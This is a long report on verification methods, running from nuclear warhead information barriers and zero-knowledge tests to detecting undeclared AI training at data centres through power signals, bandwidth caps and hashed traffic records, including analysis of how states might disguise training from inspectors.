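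On 16 August 2000, Russian officials at Los Alamos watched a second device measure a real pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. This demonstration was not part of the initiative, though many of the same experts took part. The United States hoped to use the technology at Mayak, a Russian storage facility it was helping to build for up to 34 tons of plutonium. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* explains that Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from weapons, but Russia treated the plutonium's mass and isotopic composition as secret.

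The device tested six attributes. Three came from the Trilateral Initiative, and the others were the age of the plutonium, its symmetry and the absence of plutonium oxide. The mass threshold was 500 grams, which revealed nothing secret because the United States had already disclosed that all its plutonium pits contain at least that much. The Americans first measured two ordinary samples in open mode, then the pit in secure mode. The Russians then chose one of the ordinary samples, and the Americans measured it again in secure mode to show that the answers stayed the same. The device confirmed that the pit had the declared characteristics without revealing classified information.

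This is good evidence that a host can let a rival's officials watch such a measurement without revealing the warhead's design, but much weaker evidence that the device would detect cheating. The hosts built it themselves and used it to measure a genuine pit.

Langner and colleagues report that the prototypes also had intermittent problems in secure mode that did not appear in open mode, where engineers could see diagnostic information. They spent a long time looking for the causes. In a real inspection, an unexplained failure might look like cheating, and the inspectors could not ask to see the data. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, with a one-way link so that the host could not use the display to tamper with the device.

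By the autumn of 2002, new US and Russian administrations had decided to end the initiative. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report from a research centre in Vienna, records that they declared it a success and left it to the two states to negotiate agreements with the IAEA. Those negotiations never took place. Scientists later completed a prototype of the AVNG and demonstrated it in 2009.

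Britain and Norway began working on this in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the two countries had to design everything without discussing weapon secrets. They agreed on one design for an information barrier and each built a copy. The barrier consisted of a germanium detector and a battery-powered box that showed a green or red light and then deleted the data. Norway and the United Kingdom reported in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) that both copies worked in a June 2009 exercise with a mock bomb. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so the exercise tested the procedure more than the physics.

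Tests on plutonium followed in the autumn of 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. The device had to determine whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed value in samples of several hundred grams. The engineers then changed its software to improve accuracy, and in 2014 they tested it on internationally recognised reference samples. Norway and the United Kingdom's 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, concludes that the device can confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but calls it a research tool and gives no error rates.

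Its algorithm later turned out to have weaknesses. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) re-examined the project's data in *Investigating the method of UK*. They work at Norwegian institutions, some of which had taken part in the project. Their preliminary results showed discrepancies in how the software fitted the gamma peaks, and they thought the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also analysed how a host might use other radioactive sources to spoil the result. A 2010 rehearsal at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment had raised a related worry, because the hosts would not explain how the warhead container was made and the inspectors could not judge whether it might help to fool the detector.

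No treaty has used an information barrier to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead. Treaties have relied on counting missiles, bombers and launchers, and New START's radiation detectors were used only to check that objects the host declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear. Panda and McKeon argue that politics has been the main obstacle. The end of the Trilateral Initiative fits that view well, since the governments gave up even though they had a tested concept and a draft legal agreement. But the inspectors still had no agreed way to authenticate the equipment, so resolving the political problems alone would not have been enough.

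### A measurement that cancels the secret

An information barrier records a secret and then has to hide it. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads without recording the secret. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

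Glaser and colleagues explained the principle with marbles in their earlier paper. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob cannot work out that number because he does not know how many marbles the buckets started with.

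In a warhead inspection, neutrons take the place of the marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead, and an array of detectors behind it counts how many get through at each point. These counts would form a radiograph, a picture much like a medical X-ray, which would be highly secret. The detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny liquid droplets. A neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so new ones add to any already there. The tubes have no electronics for either side to tamper with.

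Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each tube to neutrons until it holds a preload. If N is the agreed final total and m is the number of bubbles that a real warhead should add at that position, the preload is N − m. A matching warhead then brings the total to

(N − m) + m = N.

Suppose N is 5,000, as in the 2014 simulations. The host might expect 4,000 new bubbles in a tube behind a thin part of the warhead, and so preload it with 1,000. It might expect only 1,500 in a tube behind a dense part, and preload that one with 3,500. Both tubes, like all the others, finish at about 5,000. The inspector would have seen the same counts with no warhead there, so the picture reveals only that the warhead matches.

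The totals will vary around 5,000 because neutrons arrive at random. The standard deviation of such counts, a measure of their spread, is the square root of the expected total. Here it is √5,000, or about 71, so roughly two-thirds of the tubes should finish between 4,929 and 5,071. If the host had replaced some of the dense material and 1,900 neutrons registered where the inspector expected 1,500, that tube would finish at about 5,400, more than five standard deviations too high. A real warhead would almost never produce such a total.

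A fake that added only 50 bubbles would be hard to distinguish from random variation in a single tube. The inspector could look for the same small difference across many tubes or use a longer exposure. With N at 50,000, the difference would grow to 500 but the standard deviation only to 224.

The noise could also reveal the secret if the host preloaded each tube with an exact number of bubbles. With exactly 3,500 in one tube and 1,000 in the other, only the new bubbles would vary, with a standard deviation of √1,500, or about 39, in the first tube and √4,000, or about 63, in the second. After enough repetitions, an inspector could reconstruct the radiograph from these differences in spread. The host avoids this by making a fresh preload with neutrons each time, so that the preload also varies at random. The two sources of variation then combine to give the same spread of about 71 in every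 tube.

The design stays secret only if the inspected object matches the reference. If the host presents a fake, the picture shows where it differs from the reference, which gives the host another reason not to cheat. But an honest host that prepared a preload badly could leak information in the same way, and would have to explain why its real warhead had failed the test.

### Why the inspector chooses at random

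The inspector cannot look at the preloads beforehand, because they are a negative of the secret radiograph. This seems to let the host cheat easily. If a fake lets f neutrons register at some position, the host can preload N − f bubbles there, and the fake's count will also reach N.

To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of tubes, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the warhead under inspection and which on the trusted reference warhead. The choice makes no difference to an honest host, whose two sets are interchangeable. A host with a fake can't use two identical sets, because either the fake or the reference would produce a wrong picture. The host would need one set matched to each object, and if the inspector swapped them, both pictures would be wrong.

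A cheating host therefore has a one-in-two chance of passing a round, assuming the inspector notices any mismatch. Its chance of passing five rounds, each with new preloads, is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. Slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the inspector's confidence as 50 per cent after the first round and 95 per cent after the fifth.

Several warheads can go through together. If there are n objects including the reference, and β is the chance that the inspector overlooks a mismatch, a cheating host escapes with a probability of at most

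1/n + β(1 − 1/n),

as Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate. With ten objects and a β of 10 per cent, this is 19 per cent. A second, independent round would reduce it to under 4 per cent.

The host must finish the preloads before it learns the inspector's choice. The hashed list of chip serial numbers relies on the same rule.

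Random pairing does not protect against rigged tubes that always finish with a count near 5,000. In the scheme that Philippe and colleagues describe, the inspector therefore takes some tubes home to test. After the measurement, the inspector also picks some used tubes. Staff compress these to remove the bubbles, then expose them again to check that they still count properly.

### Tests in the laboratory

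The 2014 results came from computer simulations. Philippe and colleagues then built a small version at Princeton, with two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. They hid the cubes under a hood, put seven bubble detectors behind them and added up ten exposures to reach an N of 1,191. They combined each object's seven differences from N into one mismatch score, which should average about 7 for a true match.

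| Object under the hood | Mismatch score | Chance of a score at least this high from a true match |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 6.6 | 47 per cent |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | 453 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | About 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 18 | 1.3 per cent |

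The method easily caught the cruder fakes. The result for the replaced cube was less certain, and an inspector who rejected items on evidence that weak would also reject about one real item in 77. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter test or more repetitions for such cases. Their experiment used only one angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material.

Vavrek and colleagues raise the more serious objection that fast neutrons pass through different isotopes of the same element in much the same way. A host might replace weapon-grade material with a cheaper substitute that produces a similar neutron image. The Princeton group has proposed using several neutron energies to make such a swap harder.

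A rival method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is designed to tell isotopes apart. R. Scott Kemp and colleagues proposed it in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016). A beam of high-energy photons passes through the warhead, where each isotope absorbs photons at its own precise energies. The weakened beam then strikes a foil containing the same isotopes, which absorbs and re-emits some of the remaining photons at those energies. Thick lead shields the detectors from the warhead's radiation, so they measure only the foil's emissions. This signal is weaker if the warhead contains more uranium or the foil contains less. The host keeps the foil's thickness secret, so the inspector should not be able to work out how much uranium the warhead contains. Instead, the inspector compares the signals of a reference warhead and a test warhead measured with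 the same foil.

Vavrek and colleagues tried this with sheets of depleted uranium between plastic blocks. They divided the difference between two signals by its uncertainty and treated any result above 3 as an alarm. When they replaced all the uranium with a matching weight of lead, the results in three tests ranged from 7.9 to 10.7. Replacing half of the uranium gave 4.6, and measuring a genuine object again gave 1.7. Each object took about an hour to measure.

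Real warheads are much thicker, so the same equipment would take thousands of times longer on some designs. Vavrek and colleagues calculate that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million could check one uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes per angle. The hardest plutonium design would take about five hours.

The MIT method gives the inspector more data than the Princeton one, and so more opportunity to work out the secret. Each of the signal's several peaks provides an equation relating the unknown thicknesses of the warhead and the foil. With enough equations, an inspector might be able to solve for both. The proposed defence is to put extra plates of the same materials in the beam. If the warhead contains a thickness D of uranium and the plates add an unknown amount ΔD, the inspector can learn only D + ΔD. In 2026, researchers were still working on the mathematics of reconstructing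 objects from this method's data.

Sandia National Laboratories was more concerned about how little the inspector controls in the Princeton method, since the host makes the preloads and handles the detectors. Its paper *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* describes an alternative that places two objects on opposite sides of one detector. A cylinder with a pattern of openings rotates around the detector, and one half of the pattern is the inverse of the other. If the objects are identical, radiation from one exactly replaces what the cylinder blocks from the other, so the count stays constant. The inspector can watch the data live and perhaps run the equipment. In a test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the count stayed constant for two identical half-spheres of plutonium oxide but not for two different objects. However, a slight misalignment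 could reveal an object's outline, and the two sides would still need to agree on a first, authentic warhead.

The newest test combines a physical method with a very simple information barrier. The MIT group had also developed a version that uses slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies. In I-Connect007's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb*, the group describes successful tests with a filter that scrambles the data before anyone measures them. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) went further in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. They built a circuit from separate analogue components that counts neutrons in only a few chosen energy ranges and does not record the full spectrum. Both sides could probably check such a circuit more easily than a computer, but it is still a proof of concept.

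All the template methods depend on warheads of the same design being nearly identical. Training runs differ in size, data and code, so an inspector at a data centre could not expect to use one recorded run as the reference for all the others. One advantage computations have over warheads is that the host can repeat them and let the inspector's equipment compare the results.

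## Telling training from other work without seeing the code

Once inspectors know how many chips a site holds, they still have to check that the chips do only the declared kinds of work. Reading the host's code would help, but it would also expose some of the secrets the host most wants to keep. Researchers have therefore tried to recognise training from outward signs, such as the current a chip draws. Three studies from 2026 measured how well this works.

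### Why training leaves an electrical trace

Training repeats the same three-phase step many times. In the forward pass, the chip runs the model on some data and gets an output. In the backward pass, it calculates how much each weight contributed to the error in that output. In the optimizer update, it adjusts the weights. Inference consists only of forward passes.

These phases use the chip differently. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it. The optimizer update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw drops briefly and sharply.

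An inspector can detect these changes with a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that clips round a power cable. When the current in the cable changes, the magnetic field around it also changes, which produces a small voltage in the loop. Nobody has to cut the cable, open the chip or install software. The coil belongs to the inspector, so the host cannot falsify its readings without tampering with the equipment. However, the coil registers only changes in current, so it cannot measure total power use.

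### Learning from examples of training

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped such a coil round the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They ran inference and three kinds of training with each of 17 openly available models, which had 4 to 21 billion weights. They also ran 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. They made ten five-second recordings of each of the 93 workloads, for a total of 930.

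They used most of these recordings to build a classifier, a program that learns to sort things into categories from labelled examples. When tested on recordings of models missing from those examples, it correctly distinguished training, inference and non-AI work 97 per cent of the time. The optimizer update was the most recognisable sign of training, and Gargiulo and Kulp had ensured that every training recording contained at least one complete update. An inspector who recorded five seconds at a random moment might miss an update, and so would need to record for longer.

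Inspectors could get data more easily from the chip's own sensors. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, once a second. They collected about 117 chip-hours of data from nine kinds of chip, and their classifier told training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It misclassified about 3 per cent of the other work as training. When they left one kind of chip out of the examples and tested the classifier on it, accuracy on ordinary work stayed above 99 per cent. This suggests that inspectors would not need a new classifier for every kind of chip.

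The weakness of this method is that the host's software reads the sensors. As Gargiulo and Kulp point out, a host could invent the readings or send old ones from a permitted workload. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold only if special hardware prevents this.

Both teams also acted as a host trying to disguise its training. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, testing the classifier on each one after giving it examples of the other three. It detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time but the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule based on the dip in power during the optimizer update raised that to at least 98 per cent. They wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so its success is little evidence of how well it would work against a new one. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

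In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then improved the classifier. It averaged about 95 per cent accuracy on disguises missing from its examples. In the last round, the pretend cheat could study the previous version of the classifier, and accuracy on unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected it at least 99.6 per cent of the time. This is encouraging because a large run needs thousands of chips, though they tested no more than eight together.

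A government would probably have the skill and patience to find the best disguises, so the lowest figures matter most. A large run lasts for weeks, though, so inspectors would get many chances to catch it. If each recording had a 43 per cent chance of revealing the run, ten independent recordings would all miss it only 0.4 per cent of the time. But the recordings may not be independent, since a disguise that works once may work every time.

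### Learning only the declared work

Inspectors could record the workloads a host is allowed to run and treat everything else as suspicious, as Scher and Thiergart proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors would then not have to guess how a host might disguise training. To fool them, a host would have to make training look like a particular permitted workload, which should be harder than making it look like something other than training.

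Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea on one H200, using 23.4 hours of current recordings and a small model with 168 million weights. He fitted a detector only to recordings of the declared activities, which were reading users' prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The detector scored each five-second window of current by how much it differed from those recordings. He used a second set of declared recordings to choose the score at which the detector would flag a window. It raised an alarm if it flagged three out of five successive windows.

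On the test day, Kimpson hid short bursts of training inside declared inference. The detector caught all 188 complete bursts, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. This count slightly overstates the detector's performance, because 47 of the bursts began while an alarm was already on. In separate tests with five kinds of disguise, the detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training.

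These figures are impressive for a detector that had no examples of training. But the disguises did not adapt to the detector, and did not include the one that caused the most trouble in the other two studies. A conventional classifier that Kimpson fitted to examples from the same chip also caught all 188 bursts. The main advantage of his method is therefore that inspectors do not have to collect examples of cheating. It has not yet been shown to catch more cheating than a conventional classifier does.

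The classifiers give an alarm for training, whereas Kimpson's detector gives one for any undeclared work. When he ran undeclared non-AI work, the detector was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time and the classifier gave no alarm. The detector would therefore also give an alarm for military work that is permitted but secret.

Kimpson compares his reference recordings to the template in warhead verification. He does not extend the comparison to the classifiers, but they resemble an attribute check because they look for general properties of training, which people disguising training tried to hide. As with warheads, a template check depends on the first example being genuine.

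A faulty reference can cause either obvious false alarms or missed training that goes unnoticed. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference altogether, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would have noticed the mistake. But when some training got into the reference, the detector came to accept training as normal and missed hidden training, without raising any alarm on declared work that would have revealed the problem. For one kind of hidden run, this happened when training made up only about 5 per cent of the recordings used to set the threshold. An honest mistake had a similar effect. When Kimpson used idle time to set the threshold but left it out of the recordings the detector learned from, the detector missed all 188 bursts.

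He recommends that inspectors supervise the reference recordings and regularly test the detector on known training. The test has to resemble the training that a host might hide, because a partly corrupted detector can still catch the obvious kind. Inspectors should also record the reference on several days, because a detector that used a reference from a single session flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days.

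Supervising the recordings brings back some of the secrecy problem, because the inspectors have to be sure what is running. Scher and Thiergart would give inspectors temporary access to the code, and suggest that they might have to live on site, with limits on contact with their own country, until what they had learned was out of date. The host could at least use harmless data, since a model should produce much the same signal when answering questions about sport as about cybersecurity.

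### What the raw recordings could reveal

Most earlier research on these signals was about stealing secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used physical signals to recover the designs and weights of neural networks. Other attackers reconstructed users' text from the way some models divide work among their internal parts. Rahman and Tajdari mention an experiment in which researchers worked out a network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cables, where an inspector's coil would go.

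The coil also collects far more data than the inspector needs. Kimpson took about 200,000 16-bit measurements a second, or some 35 gigabytes a day from one chip. The inspector only needs to know whether the chip did undeclared work that day, which can be recorded in a single bit.

An information barrier could reduce the recording to that one bit on site. Kimpson's program already reduces each window to 25 numbers before judging it, so the barrier would not have to store the original signal. The barrier could also sample less often. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current ten million times a second, but their classifier did almost as well with one sample in 256. The timing of the answers would need limits too, because an alarm light that anyone could watch all day would show when the host started and stopped each job. One answer a day would reveal much less.

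Baker and colleagues outlined such an arrangement in July 2025. The host would inspect the sensors, which would never leave the site, and secure computers would analyse the readings. They warned that many of the technologies in their report "have yet to be built or stress-tested". The three studies from 2026 do not describe a working barrier either. The researchers recorded their own workloads, which were not secret, and analysed the data directly. Kimpson published the recordings, as did Gargiulo and Kulp. The studies are good evidence that inspectors could recognise training, but not that they could do so without learning anything else. Warhead inspectors are further ahead, because governments have built information barriers and tried them on real plutonium.

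Readings from the chip's own sensors would reveal less. Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because it never accesses the weights, data or code. But over several months the readings would still show the pace of a laboratory's training runs, so they should go through a barrier as well.

### From one chip to 100,000

Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That sounds tolerable for one chip, but if inspectors watched each of 100,000 chips separately, they could expect

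100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour.

Even this figure is unreliable, because it comes from a single alarm and the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The detector raised no false alarms in the other 0.475 hours, when the chip was generating answers, but that is too short a test to be reassuring. When a test produces no false alarms, the highest plausible rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about three divided by the test's length. Here that is 3 ÷ 0.475, or 6.3 alarms an hour, which would mean 630,000 an hour across the site.

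For the whole site to have only one false alarm a day, the detector could raise only one in every 2.4 million chip-hours, about 270,000 times fewer than Kimpson observed. Inspectors could at least confirm such a low rate quickly if they had access to a large cluster whose operator they knew to be honest. Running 100,000 chips for three days without an alarm would be enough.

It is better to combine the results from all the chips, since a large training run uses many at once. At Kimpson's rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 190 false alarms a minute. If these were independent, the number would usually vary by only about 14 either way. A hidden run on 1,000 chips that set off an alarm on each of them would raise the total to nearly 1,200, far more than chance would plausibly produce. Inspectors could investigate only when the total rose above, say, 300.

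However, the false alarms would often not be independent. A software update or a sudden change in customers' requests could set off false alarms on thousands of chips in the same minute. The barrier would also have to combine the results before anyone saw them, because a map of which chips raised alarms would show how the host divides up its cluster.

Inspectors would not need a coil on every chip. If a hidden run used 1 per cent of the site's chips, coils on 300 randomly chosen chips would have a 95 per cent chance of covering at least one chip in the run, by the same sampling calculation as for counting chips. Together, the 300 coils would produce about 34 false alarms an hour. Baker and colleagues note that a sensor for every chip might require making and installing millions of sensors, while one for each rack would be cheaper but less precise. Kimpson has not tested using one probe to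 monitor several chips at once, so the accuracy of a rack-level coil is unknown.

### Measuring the whole site

Inspectors could also put a single meter on the site's electricity supply. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results, about once a second. Their power use drops by roughly 30 per cent during the exchange, so the site's consumption rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Requests to a chatbot arrive at irregular times, so they produce no such rhythm.

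*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this rhythm with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needs at least two meter readings a second. Most smart meters at American businesses record only every 15 minutes or every hour, according to Parshall, so inspectors would have to install their own.

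With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute period, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore added up the evidence over 24 hours and raised an alarm only when the total was very unlikely to be chance. In 2,000 simulated days of honest work, this produced three false alarms, or about one every two years for each site, compared with 11,400 an hour.

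The method also worked fairly well against attempts to disguise training. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight disguises, and only one seriously weakened the method. The strongest version of that disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the 24-hour test still caught 87 per cent of the runs that used it. In small-scale experiments, a host using this disguise needed 93 per cent more computation to train an equally good model.

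All the detection results came from simulated power data. The simulation of training draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues made their own model of inference and have not checked it against a real site. Legitimate work that repeats regularly, such as running a model through a long list of test questions, might produce a similar rhythm. Some data centres may also install equipment to smooth their demand to help the power grid, which would hide the rhythm unless the meter was between that equipment and the chips. If the agreement allowed small training runs, these would have a rhythm too, and the method cannot show whether a run is above the limit.

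An inspector cannot reliably infer the size of a run from its total energy use, because the energy per operation varies with the kind of arithmetic, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the host controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work an inspector could rule out by comparing a host's power use with its declaration. Their measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips showed that, in the worst case, the inspector could rule out almost none. The power readings were consistent with hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.

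If the inspector could also use replay, rerunning the declared work to measure the energy it needed, the uncertainty fell to 5.9 per cent under the most favourable conditions. That would be good enough for a small site. But if the same percentage held for a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, the host could hide as much work as 5,900 of them could do at full speed, enough to complete the 1.6 × 10²⁵-operation run from the earlier example in about a month.

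### Limiting the links between chips

An agreement could make training impractical rather than rely on inspectors to detect it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site's chips into groups, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and switches by eye and leave cameras to watch them, without access to the code.

This would work because training and inference send very different amounts of data. When a large model is trained in the usual way, each group of chips works on its own share of the data, and after every step the groups exchange updates for all of the model's weights. In inference, a group only has to receive questions and send back answers. Scher and Thiergart made a rough calculation for groups of 128 chips, based on Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights. Each group would need to send 131 gigabytes a second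 during training but only 85 kilobytes a second during inference, about 1.5 million times less.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each update takes up two bytes, so that a full set comes to 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second would need

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes, to send it. If the calculation for each step takes six seconds, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting, and training would take more than 250 times as long.

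Newer methods avoid most of this waiting. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging anything, and can keep training while the data travel. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that INTELLECT-1's developers trained it over the internet in 2024, with its chips exchanging updates only once every 38 minutes. At that pace, a 27-minute transfer would cause no delay.

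Developers can also compress the updates. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the developers of the model Covenant-72B made them 146 times smaller with almost no loss of quality. Together, these methods considerably change the effect of a cap.

| Speed of the link | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time after 146-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second, common in data centres | 40 seconds | Under a second |
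| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 18 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 30 hours |

Even a link of 100 megabits a second, the speed of an ordinary home connection, would be fast enough for an exchange every 38 minutes. Rahman reaches a similar conclusion from published research, and estimates that training over such links would cost about three times as much as training in one place. Copies of the model that train separately drift apart, and Rahman expects the resulting loss to grow with the number of copies. It is also uncertain whether compression would work as well on a model with a trillion weights.

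Caps in the gigabit range therefore offer little protection. Parshall makes a similar point about the 25-gigabit limit in MIRI's draft treaty, which helps determine which groups of chips count as one cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes other researchers' warning that the usefulness of network restrictions is "increasingly questionable", since large training runs can now be done with a hundredth of the bandwidth.

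Scher and Thiergart expected some of this. They assumed that better methods would reduce the data by a factor of 10,000, and still recommended a cap of only 1 megabit a second, which they calculated would make training about 100 times slower. On the figures in the table, each exchange under that cap would take 30 hours instead of 38 minutes, making training about 48 times slower. The cap would remain a serious obstacle, but it leaves less room for further progress in these methods than they had allowed for.

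Such a slow link would also inconvenience an honest host. Loading Llama 3.1 into a group's memory would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would let the host switch to a fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, under the inspectors' cameras. Groups that produce images or video might need an exemption. Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody hid a radio transmitter among the chips, since even a connection as fast as a 5G phone's would defeat the cap. Scher and Thiergart suggest metal enclosures that block radio signals. They think the system could be ready in under two years.

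This is probably the best of these methods for protecting secrets, because inspectors would learn little beyond the size of the groups. It would suit halls that only run chatbots, but it would not work where the host is allowed to train large models.

A change in how developers train models could weaken it further. Scher and Thiergart warn that future training might consist mostly of models generating training data, with relatively few updates to the weights. Generating that data is inference, so a cap would hardly slow it, and most of the electrical signal would look like inference. To recognise this kind of training, inspectors would need records of what the host did with the output.

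## Checking a data centre's records without reading them

A host's records would show what its chips did, including what it did with text that a model generated. But the host could alter the records before handing them over, and an inspector who read them would see customers' conversations, computer code and perhaps model weights. Several proposals use hashes to avoid both problems. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Anyone who has the data can compute the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. Changing even one letter of the data produces a completely different hash. If the inspector receives the hashes as the chips do the work, the host can keep the records but cannot change them later without being detectable.

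### From the cable to the verdict

Most of the proposals follow roughly the same procedure.

1. A device on the link between the site and the outside world copies all the traffic going in and out, and computes a hash for each small batch.
2. The device sends the hashes to the inspector, and the host gets an identical copy.
3. The host stores the traffic itself, with notes on which requests and answers each hash covers.
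4. Weeks or months later, the inspector picks some hashes at random.
5. The host supplies the matching records to a sealed computing facility, which hashes them again. If the new hashes match the old ones, nobody has altered the records.
6. The facility replays the computation. It runs the declared model on the same request and compares the result with the answer that left the site.
7. The facility releases a verdict and nothing else.

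*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the bookkeeping with an example in which each hash covers 150 packets, the small units in which networks send data, and a model's answers to two customers fill 120 and 70 packets. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 packets of the second. If the inspector challenges that hash, the host checks its notes and supplies both requests and both answers, and the facility has to reproduce exactly those 150 packets. Larger batches mean fewer hashes to store but more work to replay for each check, so checking a hash that covered a month of traffic would mean replaying a month of work.

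*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which Cankaya later wrote for MIRI, distinguishes three ways a check can go wrong. If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the host has failed. If the record is genuine but the replay gives a different answer, the host may have lied about the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so somebody has to investigate. If the computers inside the facility give conflicting results, no verdict leaves the facility, which also leads to an investigation. Without these distinctions, a cheating host could blame every failure on a technical fault.

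### The gateway design

Cankaya and colleagues give the most detailed description of the device on the link, which they call a Secure Gateway Device. Traffic from the internet usually arrives encrypted, and a computer at the edge of the site decrypts it. The gateway sits just behind that computer, where it can hash readable requests before they reach the chips and readable answers on their way out. If the host also encrypts traffic inside the site, the gateway hashes the encrypted version and the host stores the keys with its records. This arrangement may not satisfy the strictest security rules. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya) mentions encrypted traffic as a possible sticking point in its report on a workshop.

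The inspector sees the hashes, when they arrive and, later, the verdicts. An optical splitter on the fibre gives the host a copy of everything the inspector receives, and the host can recompute the hashes to check that nothing else is leaving. Each hash covers an agreed amount of traffic, so the inspector could still work out how busy the site is from the number of hashes.

A cheating host might hide messages in details that the hashes don't cover, such as the gaps between packets or the port numbers that computers choose when they connect. Even a choice between two port numbers could carry about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 requests a second. The gateway therefore overwrites details such as port numbers with random numbers that both sides help to generate, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule.

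The inspector might try to guess what the hashes conceal. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical model has about 200,000 to choose from. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the inspector could compute all 200,000 hashes in advance and read every answer by matching its hashes against that list. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. If about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a sentence, that is enough to guess about seven tokens in a row. The researchers recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing about 100 packets together. Unpredictable details in the records, such as exact times, would also prevent the inspector from guessing the contents.

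### Storage and cost

The host has to keep the records for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues estimate what this would cost for a site with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second all year. They assume that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging, and that the gateway hashes each packet separately.

| | Inspector | Host |
|---|---|---|
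| What it stores | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ hashes of 32 bytes | The full text of every packet sent |
| Volume in a year | 200 petabytes | 1,260 petabytes |
| Hard drives, at €500 for 28 terabytes | About €3.6 million | About €22.5 million |

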